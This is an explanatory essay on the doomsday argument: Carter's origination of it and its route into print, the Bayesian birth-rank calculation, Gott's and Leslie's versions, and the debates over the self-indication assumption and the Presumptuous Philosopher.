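# Carter's doomsday argument and the risk of human extinction

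## Carter's unpublished argument and how it reached print

The doomsday argument is a piece of probabilistic reasoning about how many humans will ever live. Brandon Carter, a theoretical physicist who works mostly on black holes and cosmology, came up with it in the early 1980s. If all humans who will ever live were numbered in order of birth, anyone alive today would have a number near 100 billion. That number would be ordinary if humanity died out within a few centuries. If humanity instead lasted for millions of years and settled the galaxy, the list would run to many trillions, and everyone now alive would be very near its start. A number near 100 billion is therefore much less surprising if humanity dies out soon, so having one is a reason to think early extinction more likely than one thought before.

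The conclusion doesn't specify when or how humanity will go extinct. Someone who starts out nearly certain that humanity will last can accept the whole argument and still be fairly certain, though less so than before. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) observes that most people who hear the argument think at first that something must be wrong with it, while a small minority find it obviously right. Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but that most of the quick refutations fail too.

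### Ranks, priors and random observers

A person's *birth rank* is their place in the order of all human births. Nobody knows theirs exactly, because nobody counted prehistoric births. Bostrom uses 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century, and Carter's latest figure is about 100 billion. Only the order of magnitude matters for the argument. The argument also uses the *total population*, N, which is the number of humans who will ever have lived. Because N counts people rather than years, a small enough population could spread its remaining births over a very long time.

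The *prior* probability of a hypothesis is the probability a person gives it before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability they should give it afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, gives the example of raised umbrellas in the street, which support the hypothesis of rain because people are much more likely to raise them in rain than under a clear sky. In the doomsday argument, the hypotheses are different values of N and the evidence is one's own birth rank. The resulting rise in the probability of a small N is called the *doomsday shift*.

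Carter arrived at the doomsday argument through the anthropic principle. In *Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter (1974) described the principle as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience" to the Copernican principle, the habit of assuming that our place in the universe is not special at all. Our place has to be special to some extent, since observers can only find themselves where observers can exist. This is a warning about selection effects, the distortions that arise when the way evidence is gathered lets only some of it through.

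The warning also means that we should hesitate to think our position more special than our existence requires. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, asks the reader to imagine that 100,000 technological civilisations of similar size will arise in the history of the universe. One must be the earliest, but if everybody in all of them believed that they lived in the earliest, only about one in 100,000 would be right.

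Carter's argument assumes that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's *reference class*, meaning the observers one could, for the purposes of the reasoning, have been. Bostrom calls this the *self-sampling assumption*. Carter's reference class is human beings. Without the assumption the argument fails, because a person living now would have a birth rank near 100 billion however long humanity lasts.

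### What Carter published in 1983

People usually cite Carter (1983), *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, for the doomsday argument, but the paper does not contain the argument. Carter explains there how to apply Bayes' theorem when selection effects are present, then applies the method to the evolution of intelligent life.

The first example is a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The investigator sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse. The catch does not show which animal is taking the wheat, because the trap was too small to catch a rat and a mouse would have turned up first on either theory. Carter reasons the same way about life on Earth. The only habitable planet we have been able to examine is our own, and we were bound to find life there whether life is common in the universe or extremely rare.

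In both cases, accounting for selection takes evidence away, but in Carter's main application it provides evidence. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion. The two processes are unrelated, so it is odd that these times are so close. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should have expected to arrive earlier. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter prefers the remaining possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star's stable lifetime. In that case, nearly all planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do most likely produce it in the later part of their star's stable lifetime.

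Carter then estimates how many very improbable steps evolution required. If there were many, the last should fall close to the end of the habitable period. With ten steps, for example, only about a tenth of the period would remain. The Sun seems likely to last about as long again as the Earth has already existed, so Carter concludes that there were one or two such steps.

This is the same kind of reasoning as the doomsday argument, since it draws a conclusion from *when* we find ourselves, but it concerns the past of life on Earth. The body of the paper mentions the human future only in a parenthesis, on whether our emergence might hasten or delay a change of climate. The printed discussion comes closer to the doomsday argument. The astronomer William McCrea asked about the "catastrophe" that seemed to play a part in the scheme. Carter preferred to call it a cut-off, and kept the stronger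 word for something like a man-made ecological disaster. He added that such a disaster "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle", but had nothing directly to do with that day's paper. Only someone who already knew of the doomsday argument could have recognised it in that remark.

Carter (2022), in *Doomsday Revisited*, an essay for an eightieth-birthday volume, recalls presenting the argument at a Cambridge meeting that the astrophysicist Martin Rees organised some forty years earlier. The 1983 paper seems to come from a different occasion, a discussion meeting of the Royal Society, which is based in London. The title of the proceedings, McCrea, Weinberg and Rees (1983), *The constants of physics*, gives the dates as 25 and 26 May 1983. Rees also worked on that volume, so Carter may be remembering two meetings as one. In the exchange with McCrea, Carter set the subject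 aside, which is some evidence that there were two separate occasions, though a printed discussion may not include everything that people said.

Other accounts do not settle the place or the exact date, which was some time in the early 1980s. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, dates the idea to "some fifteen years ago", or about 1981, while Leslie, writing in the same year, says a dozen years, or about 1984. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, refer to "largely unpublished lectures", in the plural, and cite the Royal Society paper for want of a better source.

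### Why Carter revised the forecast

The 2022 essay also explains why the original version was never published. That version combined the postulate that one is equally likely to be any human being with a model of how the population had grown. From the postulate, Carter inferred that the number of people still to come is probably comparable with the number who have already lived, with much larger numbers proportionally less likely. He needed the model to estimate how many had already lived, but the model was flawed.

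Carter had assumed exponential growth, with the population doubling about every 35 years. Each doubling then involves twice as many lives as the one before, so the latest includes more lives than all the earlier ones combined. The number of people who have died would be only about equal to the number now living. If the future were to contain a similar number of births, growth would have to stop drastically within a few generations, which Carter concedes one might fairly call doomsday.

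United Nations population estimates showed that the population's doubling time had roughly halved with each successive doubling. This growth is *hyperbolic*, meaning that its rate is proportional to the square of the population, whereas the rate of exponential growth is proportional to the population itself. Because each doubling period has twice as many people but lasts half as long, it includes about as many lives as the one before. Heinz von Foerster had noticed this around 1960 and estimated about ten billion lives per doubling. Carter counts some ten doublings since *Homo sapiens* emerged, which gives about 100 billion past lives, and he expects about 100 billion more.

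The count of doublings is rough. Halving today's population of eight billion ten times gives eight million, which is closer to the population when farming began than when the species originated. But twenty doublings would raise the total only to 200 billion, and Carter claims no more than order-of-magnitude accuracy.

How long 100 billion births would last depends on how many people are alive at once. A steady population of ten billion, living seventy years each, would reach that number in about 700 years. If the population instead declined as a mirror image of its growth, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before, the same births would be spread over as many millennia as the whole human past. Carter says that the argument leaves the choice between these futures open, as an "effectively political" question, but that it excludes both perpetual growth and a large population sustained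 forever. "Excludes" is too strong, because Carter calls the evidence weak in the same essay, and weak evidence can make endless growth less probable without ruling it out.

Carter gave up the exponential model but kept the inference. When Kopf and colleagues circulated their objection to the doomsday argument in 1994, he sent a lengthy reply and, they report, continued to disagree.

### Is the revised version encouraging?

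Carter thinks the outcome is discouraging for anyone who hopes that humanity will survive into the distant future, but it is supposed to be "relatively encouraging" for those who fear something like a third world war in their own lifetimes. The reason is that the people alive at the time of such a war would be a small share of all the humans who ever lived. Under exponential growth, the last doubling before a sudden end contains about half of everybody who ever lived, so belonging to it would not be unusual. Under hyperbolic growth, with ten doublings behind us, it contains about a tenth. A final war fought now would kill some ten billion people out of the 100 billion or so who had ever lived, so a random human being would probably not be among the victims.

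The arithmetic is right, but it does not make the war less likely. Suppose a person's birth rank is 100 billion. If the war comes soon and N is 110 billion, the chance of having exactly that rank is one in 110 billion by Carter's own postulate. If N is 200 billion, as Carter expects, the chance is one in 200 billion. Birth rank therefore favours the war by a factor of nearly two. In general, the argument raises whatever the best estimate of early extinction was, as the London Review of Books essay stresses.

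Carter's comfort must therefore come from the prior. Someone with no information about N might spread the prior evenly over its possible orders of magnitude. After taking birth rank into account, that person would give about a 9 per cent chance to N being below 110 billion and a 50 per cent chance to its being below 200 billion. But people who worry about nuclear war have information about arsenals and near misses, and may start with a probability much higher than 9 per cent. Rees, in the 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, put the chance of surviving the century at 50 per cent, and the argument can only lower that estimate.

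Appealing to symmetry does not help either. In his book, Rees explains Carter's idea as the assumption that we live "neither among the very first nor the very last of our species". A blog essay, *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004), replies that the second half of this assumption would apply just as well to tigers and pandas, and would entitle us to stop worrying about meteors until another sixty billion people had been born. So the assumption is encouraging only compared with Carter's first version, which predicted extinction within a few generations.

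### From rumour to print

The first version was the one that spread. Frank Tipler, a physicist who wrote on the anthropic principle, told the philosopher John Leslie about it. According to Ćirković's annotated bibliography, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, the first exposition in print was Leslie's "Risking the World's End", published in May 1989 in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. Leslie followed it with an article in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1990, a long series of papers and replies to critics, and a book, *The end of the world* (1996), which presents the argument alongside a survey of actual dangers, from diseases to high-energy physics experiments.

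Leslie was "working only from rumours about how Carter was running it", a phrase quoted in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* (McCutcheon, 2018). The version that philosophers have debated since, with its comparison to numbered balls in an urn, is therefore Leslie's reconstruction, and McCutcheon thinks it is cruder than anything Carter's published principles support. The population figures also changed. In 1990 Leslie wrote that up to about 30 per cent of all humans born so far were still alive. By 1996 the figure was roughly one in ten, which agrees with Carter's revised history.

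Two other physicists published their own versions. Kopf and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Holger Bech Nielsen in *Acta Physica Polonica*. Bostrom dates Nielsen's version to 1981, which would put it before Leslie's, but the volume number that Kopf and colleagues give is from 1989. Bostrom adds that Nielsen, too, may have got the idea from Tipler. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, found the argument independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993, as one case of a general rule for predicting how long anything will last from how long it has already lasted.

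The name "doomsday argument" came from Tipler. Carter objected in 1994 that the end of human history as we know it need not be a gloomy "doom", and the 2022 essay still calls the label melodramatic.

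## How birth rank raises the probability of early extinction

To calculate the doomsday shift, one has to know how likely a given birth rank is under each hypothesis about the total population. By the self-sampling assumption, all ranks from 1 to N are equally likely, so the probability of having a particular rank r is

P(r | N) = 1/N if N ≥ r, and 0 if N < r.

The zero rules out any total that humanity has already passed. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) derive the same formula in two steps. A person with your exact characteristics, including your birth rank, can exist only if humanity produces at least r people. If that person exists, the chance that a random human is that person is 1/N.

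By Bayes' theorem, we then multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by this likelihood. If two hypotheses both give totals of at least r, this multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller total by the ratio of the larger total to the smaller. That ratio doesn't depend on r, so a rough estimate of r is enough.

### Balls in urns

Most explanations of the argument use urns. In Bostrom's version, one urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and another holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You pick an urn without knowing which it is, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so even odds become 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small urn, a probability of 99.999 per cent. This step is uncontroversial, and Bostrom offered to play the game for money against anyone who denied it.

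Bostrom argues that drawing a 7 favours the small urn because a 7 is much more probable there than in the large urn. This is his answer to the objection that a 7 is nothing special, since every number is improbable in the large urn. Moreover, some draws, such as ball 500,000, would have ruled out the small urn, so the others must count in its favour. Bostrom applies this reasoning to people by imagining someone in an isolation chamber who does not know their birth rank and thinks it equally likely that few or many humans will ever live. Learning a rank too high for the smaller total would rule that total out, so learning a low rank must make it more probable.

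The calculation doesn't depend on the low rank being "exceptionally early", as Leslie usually describes it. Mark Greenberg, in the London Review of Books essay, gives the example of an urn that holds either 20 or 40 names. If your name is the 20th drawn, this favours 20 names, even though 20th is in the middle of 40.

Another of Greenberg's urn examples is more damaging to the doomsday argument. The urn holds either 10 or 100 balls, but balls 11 to 100 are so heavy that they sink out of reach. Ball 3 is equally likely to come up in both cases, so drawing it is no evidence of how many balls the urn holds. The likelihood of drawing a particular ball is 1/N only if the draw is random over all N balls in the urn. Nobody drew us at random from all the humans who will ever live, so the argument needs the self-sampling assumption, which says we should reason as if someone had.

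Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, treats such assumptions as testable empirical claims and concludes that they fail the tests. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now*, thinks the evidence supports them, because people who look up their blood type or country of birth mostly find themselves in one of the more common groups. But this only compares them with other people alive now, and no one can check how typical their date of birth is compared with those of people not yet born.

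### How much depends on the prior

*The Doomsday Argument* works through a case with two hypotheses: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose that the evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives the smaller total a prior probability of 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. A birth rank of 60 billion is possible on both hypotheses, and one total is 1,000 times the other. The odds therefore become 1,000 to 19, and the probability of the smaller total rises to about 98 per cent:

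(0.05 ÷ 200 billion) / (0.05 ÷ 200 billion + 0.95 ÷ 200 trillion) ≈ 0.98.

The result is so dramatic because there are only two candidates and they are very far apart. Other choices give very different answers:

| Prior for 200 billion | Rival total | Factor by which the odds rise | Posterior for 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 trillion | 1,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 2 trillion | 10 | 34% |
| 5% | 400 billion | 2 | 10% |
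| 0.1% | 200 trillion | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 200 trillion | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A more realistic prior would include totals in between. Suppose we keep 5 per cent for 200 billion but split the remaining 95 per cent evenly between 400 billion and 200 trillion. Birth rank then raises the probability of 200 billion only to 17 per cent, but lowers that of 200 trillion from 47.5 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent. So the argument reduces the probability of an enormous future much more than it increases the probability of an imminent end.

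Neglecting the prior can make the argument look sillier than it is. In 1998, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver pointed out that a reader could also apply it to the minutes of life since first hearing of it, and claimed that the reader should then expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is so small that even a large shift would leave it small. He also argues that our rough knowledge of how long other people live cancels the shift altogether.

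### Leslie's 40 per cent

Leslie's own estimate is far below 98 per cent. In the 1996 essay, Leslie starts with a 5 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, a "guesstimate" based on dangers such as nuclear and biological warfare, and raises it to 40 per cent after taking the doomsday argument into account. This increases the odds of extinction from 1:19 to 2:3, or by a factor of about 13.

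This factor is modest by the essay's own numbers. If humanity dies out soon, about one in ten of all humans will have been alive at the same time as us. If it survives for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, Leslie says, the share might be one in 10,000, or less than one in ten million. The first share is at least 1,000 times larger than the others, and a factor of 1,000 would have raised the probability of early extinction from 5 per cent to 98 per cent.

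The essay doesn't explain the gap, but Leslie's other work suggests a reason. In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (1997) concedes that the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic, because there may then be no settled fact about how many humans will ever have lived. An urn contains a definite number of balls before anyone draws from it. If the human future is still open, our situation may be more like drawing one of the first ten balls before someone tosses a coin to decide whether to add the rest. That draw isn't evidence about how the coin will land. Leslie thinks the argument still counts against believing that a long future is "as good as determined".

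Bostrom disagrees that indeterminism makes a difference. One can certainly apply the self-sampling assumption to everyone who will in fact live, whether or not anything has yet settled who they will be. But the ordinary urn example doesn't support extending the assumption that far, so Leslie had some reason to be cautious. Leslie doesn't offer a rule for turning indeterminism into a factor of 13 rather than 3 or 300, and a rival total only 13 times the smaller one would produce the same factor without any indeterminism, so the 40 per cent is best read as a personal judgement.

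The 1996 book gives a slightly different figure. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell, quotes Leslie as putting the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That is a risk of 30 per cent or more, and reaching 30 per cent from a 5 per cent prior would mean multiplying the odds by about 8. Bracewell complained that after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie only reported a feeling instead of combining the separate risks mathematically. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) called the application of the principle controversial, but thought one could safely conclude that the chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". That part of the conclusion depends least on the details of the prior.

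### Gott's version

Gott's version needs no explicit prior. If you observe something at a random moment of its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of its lifespan. At the start of that period, one fortieth of the lifespan has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Gott therefore predicts, with 95 per cent confidence, that the thing's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

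The Berlin Wall was eight years old when Gott saw it in 1969. Under the 50 per cent version of the rule, its remaining life would be between one third of its age and three times its age, or 2.67 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* also describes predictions that Gott made in 1993 for 44 New York stage shows. By 2001, 37 of them had closed, all within the predicted limits. If these were the 95 per cent limits, the record is less impressive than it sounds, because the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower.

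The rule's prediction for humanity depends on whether we count years or births. Our species has existed for 200,000 years, so the rule gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more. If we instead count the 60 billion births so far, the rule gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more births, and at 130 million births a year we would reach the lower limit in about twelve years. Births are the right unit if we are random humans, because a random human is far more likely to live in a crowded century than in an empty one.

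Bostrom's main objection is that Gott's rule ignores everything we know about a thing except how long it has lasted. Someone in a gang that has detonators and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't expect it to last another hundred years just because it has stood for nearly 4,000. Gott does recognise some exceptions, such as a wedding, where the guests are there because the marriage is just beginning. But we have plenty of specific information about threats to humanity, so Bostrom seems right that the rule can't replace an assessment of them.

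Gott's rule is equivalent to starting from a prior for the total population that is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. With that prior, the chance that the total population exceeds m times one's birth rank is 1/m, which gives 2.5 per cent for a multiple of 40, as in Gott's interval. Simpson reaches the same distribution from a model of many civilisations of different sizes. Gott's formula is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the threats, but Leslie's method is the one to use otherwise.

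### From births to years

Estimating a date from this argument requires assuming a birth rate. Bischoff (2026), in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, starts from 117 billion births so far. With 95 per cent confidence, we are not among the first 5 per cent of all humans, so the total is at most 20 times 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. Subtracting past births leaves 2.223 trillion, which would take 17,100 years at 130 million births a year.

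The figure of 17,100 years is an upper limit that humanity has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, although the headline makes it sound like a forecast. The same method gives a 50 per cent chance that the last birth will come within 900 years.

Simpson expresses the result as an annual risk of extinction. With about 100 billion past births and 140 million new ones a year, the risk is initially about 0.14 per cent a year. Simpson then allows for the number of past births being wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which raises the risk to roughly 0.2 per cent a year for this century. This gives a 13 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and an even chance of surviving for about 700 years.

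Simpson compares the 13 per cent with other estimates for the same period, including Rees's 50 per cent, and calls it slightly more optimistic. The comparison is misleading because Rees was judging actual dangers, which belong in the prior, while Simpson's model contains no information about any danger.

All these dates assume that births continue at about the present rate. A stable population of ten million people who live for 80 years would need only 125,000 births a year, and at that rate 100 billion births would take 800,000 years. Bostrom therefore lists a shrinking population as one way the argument could be correct without early extinction. Much longer lives would have a similar effect, since fewer births would sustain the same population.

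Recent demographic work makes a small total number of births more plausible than it seemed in the 1990s, even without a catastrophe. Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate that if fertility everywhere settled at the present American level, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, likewise find that about four-fifths of all births have already happened unless fertility rises again towards replacement level.

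However, a population that keeps shrinking eventually dies out too. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that humanity would be extinct by 2394 if the ratio of young children to adults of childbearing age kept falling by 7.5 per cent every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. Extending a five-year trend for almost four centuries is hardly a forecast, but it shows that the optimistic interpretation requires fertility to stay low until the population is much smaller, then return to replacement level and remain there.

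### Objections to the calculation

Korb and Oliver objected that a good method of inference should do better than tossing a coin, and that the doomsday argument doesn't. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be no more than twice their own rank. Only the last 501 are right. Bostrom replied that this is the boldest prediction a believer in the argument would accept at even odds, so it should come true about half the time. If everyone instead predicted a total of no more than three times their rank, 667 would be right, and with thirty times, 967 would be. This answers the objection but doesn't establish the argument, because the success rate among all 1,000 people is your own chance of being right only if you may regard yourself as a random one of them.

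Korb and Oliver also called a sample of one person "catastrophically" small, so that the prior must dominate. Bostrom points out that a single observation can be decisive. In the urn example, drawing one ball raises the probability from 50 to 99.999 per cent, and a person who found that their birth rank was 200 billion would immediately reject every smaller total. Korb and Oliver are therefore wrong that one observation can't matter much. But they are right that the prior matters a lot, because the strength of the evidence from our actual rank depends on which totals we took seriously beforehand.

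Their third complaint was that you can postpone doomsday as far as you like by considering more hypotheses. If every total number of humans up to some maximum is equally probable, raising the maximum raises the expected total, even after the doomsday shift. Bostrom replies that the same argument would have been an equally good reason not to worry during the Cuban missile crisis. The prior has to come from evidence about real threats, and no such evidence makes a total near 10²⁰ as probable as one of a few hundred billion.

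Even with this implausible prior, the shift is substantial. For a maximum of 2,048 billion births and a birth rank of 60 billion, Korb and Oliver's own calculation gives an expected total of 562 billion after the shift. Bostrom compares this with 994 billion before the shift, a fall of 43 per cent, but 994 billion is the expected number of *future* births. The expected total before the shift, excluding totals below 60 billion, is 1,054 billion, so the fall is 47 per cent.

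A more intuitive objection is that an early human who used the argument would have been badly wrong. Bostrom accepts this, but notes that if all humans guess that they are not in the first tenth, 90 per cent of them will be right. Brewer and colleagues add that every statistical method is sometimes applied to unrepresentative data, and that this doesn't refute the method. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* gives the example of a Mesopotamian farmer in 2000 BC, after some 25 billion births. The farmer's middle estimate would have been 50 billion births in total, with extinction around 219 BC, but the 95 per cent upper limit would have been 500 billion births, which humanity has still not reached.

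So early humans' record of correct and mistaken predictions neither refutes nor supports the argument. At any date, the number of people born so far already exceeds the 95 per cent limit for exactly the first 5 per cent of them, whatever happens afterwards. If humanity eventually totals 200 trillion people, the limit will have been wrong for the first 10 trillion, including everyone alive today.

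Greenberg objects that we are necessarily alive when we consider our place in history, which excludes people living at other times from the draw. Bostrom answers that anyone who considers this must be alive at the time, but may be mistaken or ignorant about what time it is. So we can ask how probable each birth rank would be for someone who didn't know theirs. This defeats Greenberg's claim of necessity but leaves a reasonable doubt, since we do know roughly when we live. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom admits that it is unclear whether anyone could have all our evidence about the risks without any indication of their birth rank, and that sceptics may still object on this ground.

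Greenberg also argues that "Doom Soon" always means soon after the present, so people at any date would stand in the same relation to it and could learn nothing from their birth rank. Bostrom replies that the phrase can be replaced with a fixed total number of humans who will ever live, and this reply is fully convincing. Someone whose birth rank is 300 billion can rule out a total of 200 billion, while someone whose rank is 60 billion cannot.

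Greenberg's remaining objection is harder to answer. If you could have been any of the trillions of people in a long human future, you might well not have existed in a short one, and the calculation leaves this out. If the first 100 billion people would have been the same in both cases, you would have had your present birth rank no matter how many people came later, and the likelihood of having that rank would not be 1/N.

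## Whether one's own existence cancels the shift

The most influential refutation of the doomsday argument starts from Greenberg's suggestion that you might not have existed in a shorter human history. If so, your existence is evidence for a large total population, which counteracts the evidence of your low birth rank. The *self-indication assumption* is the general rule that your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply.

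The two effects cancel exactly. Take the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion again, with a prior of 5 per cent for the smaller, which birth rank alone raised to 98 per cent. The odds start at 1 to 19 and change twice:

You exist: (1 × 200 billion) : (19 × 200 trillion) = 1 : 19,000

Your birth rank is r: (1 ÷ 200 billion) : (19,000 ÷ 200 trillion) = 1 : 19

You end with the 5 per cent you began with. The same happens with any other totals, because multiplying by N and then dividing by N changes nothing. Birth rank only rules out totals that humanity has already passed.

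The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised this objection in 1992, and Bostrom credits Kopf and colleagues with first proving, in 1994, that the cancellation is exact. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, seem to have found it independently. They accept half of the doomsday argument, that living now favours an earlier end given that we exist. The cosmologist Olum (2000) gave a longer defence in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

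### Which probability to start from

Kopf and colleagues distinguish the probability that human history contains N people from the probability that you find yourself in a history of N people. Their analogy is a pair of roads, with, say, 10 houses on one and 1,000 on the other. If you choose a road by tossing a coin, the two are equally likely. If you choose a house at random from all 1,010, it will almost certainly be on the long road. But if that house is the seventh from the north end, the two roads are equally likely again, because each has exactly one seventh house.

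Someone needs the doomsday argument's correction only if they start from the probability of finding themselves in a long history, rather than the probability of the history itself. For this reason Kopf and colleagues call the argument unnecessary, without claiming to have proved it wrong.

Ordinary estimates of extinction risk look like probabilities of possible histories, since people make them without first asking how likely they themselves were to be born. Dieks (2007) argues in *Reasoning about the future* that such estimates already reflect our place in history, since we use them to make predictions only because we know we live now, before any possible doom. Dieks (2001) had earlier called the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates the prior to the posterior without establishing what either should be.

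A believer in the argument can reply that existing is no evidence about N, so learning that you exist does not change the probability of a long history.

### Is existing evidence?

Both sides use a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If your existence is not evidence about the toss, the probability of heads starts at 50 per cent, and learning your room number raises it to 99 per cent. If your existence is evidence for tails, the probability of tails starts at 99 per cent, and learning your room number lowers it to 50 per cent.

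Olum compares this with two experiments on human volunteers. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and then draws subjects at random from a very large pool, ten for heads or 1,000 for tails. Being called is evidence of tails, since you were 100 times as likely to be called if the coin landed tails, and a low room number then cancels that evidence. In the second, the experimenter has guaranteed you a place, so being called is not evidence either way, and a low room number makes heads 99 per cent likely. These answers are uncontroversial, and the doomsday argument works only if existing is like having the guaranteed place.

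Olum thinks God's rooms differ from an experiment in which you are guaranteed a place, because everyone in God's rooms can reason in the same way, whereas the experimenter can't guarantee a place to 1,000 people if only ten may be needed. Olum also points out that the probability of heads jumps oddly without the self-indication assumption. Suppose tails would create ten billion people. If heads would create one person, you give heads a 50 per cent probability before looking at your room number, but if heads would create nobody, you give it zero. With the assumption, the probability of heads shrinks steadily as the number of people it would create falls.

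Leslie replies, in a passage Kopf and colleagues quote, that it seems wrong to treat ourselves "as if we were once immaterial souls" hoping for bodies. Bostrom adds that we could never have found out that we didn't exist. Only actual observers think of themselves as samples, so in his view our existence is evidence only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers.

Olum replies that a volunteer in a numbered room couldn't have observed being left out either, but still learns something from being there. This answers Bostrom's point better than Leslie's, because the volunteers exist whether or not the experimenter calls them, and there is no similar pool of people waiting to be born.

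### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to the self-indication assumption is a thought experiment about cosmology. In it, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two, which they find equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers and so must be a trillion times as likely.

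Birth rank can't cancel this shift, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. If one theory implied infinitely many observers and the other a finite number, the assumption would make the infinite universe certain. Bostrom thinks it absurd to settle such questions without empirical evidence, and rejects the assumption.

Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning but doubts that the two theories should start out equally probable. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar today and promises you ten dollars tomorrow. If you refuse, and you care only about the expected return, you must think the chance of payment is below one in ten. You would also refuse if the stranger promised ten million dollars, so you must think the chance of that payment is below one in ten million. If the prior probability of a theory likewise falls in proportion to the size of the universe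 it describes, this cancels the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reply to Olum that scientists prefer theories with fewer assumptions, not theories with less matter, and that cosmologists readily propose enormous or infinite universes. They also consider a case where both theories describe a universe of the same size, but observers are a trillion times denser in one, so a penalty for size makes no difference. The philosopher bets on the denser universe and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone, but the philosopher considers that far more likely than the denser theory being false, against odds of a trillion to one, and so makes the same bet again.

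Olum could respond by penalising theories for the number of observers they predict instead. But if the same penalty applied to hypotheses about humanity's future, it would cancel the factor N for existing and leave the 1/N for birth rank, which would bring back the doomsday shift. To avoid this, Olum would have to penalise theories of the universe but not hypotheses about whether humanity survives.

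*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* raises another problem with the self-indication assumption. The assumption gives probability 1 to there being more observers than any number you name, unless large numbers start out so improbable that the expected number is finite. McCutcheon can't see what would justify starting out that confident that the number isn't huge.

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that a doomsday shift can cancel the philosopher's shift even if you don't know your birth rank. Any property will do if you know you have it and both theories imply that the same number of observers have it. McCutcheon shows how to construct one. You use your life history to generate a random number between one and a trillion, then take the property of *either* living in the smaller universe *or* living in the larger one and having that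 number. Both theories imply that about a trillion trillion observers have this property. But you also know that you have the number, whichever universe you live in, and a trillion times as many observers have it in the larger universe. Taking this into account restores the philosopher's shift. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, also concludes that Monton's argument fails.

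Rejecting the self-indication assumption doesn't prevent presumptuous conclusions, however. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) gives an example. Suppose there will be a trillion humans, and that if intelligent beings live on Jupiter, there will be 10,000 times as many of them. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, you reason as a random member of the whole group, so the fact that you are human divides the odds of intelligent life on Jupiter by about 10,000 before anyone has looked for it.

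### Known and suspected civilisations

The doomsday shift can disappear even without the self-indication assumption. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion, but not which kind humanity is. A person chosen at random from all of them has a 99.9 per cent chance of living in a large one. You then learn that you are among the first 200 billion people in your own civilisation. Every civilisation has exactly 200 billion such people, so half of them live in small ones. The probability that humanity is small is therefore 50 per cent, the same as the proportion of small civilisations. Bostrom shows that if specific evidence about human affairs had led you to a different probability, the same two steps would return that probability.

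This cancellation involves only people who actually exist, so even someone who agrees with Leslie about immaterial souls could accept it. Bostrom calls the people in the other civilisations "outsiders" and argues that the doomsday argument goes wrong if it leaves them out, but Leslie disagrees.

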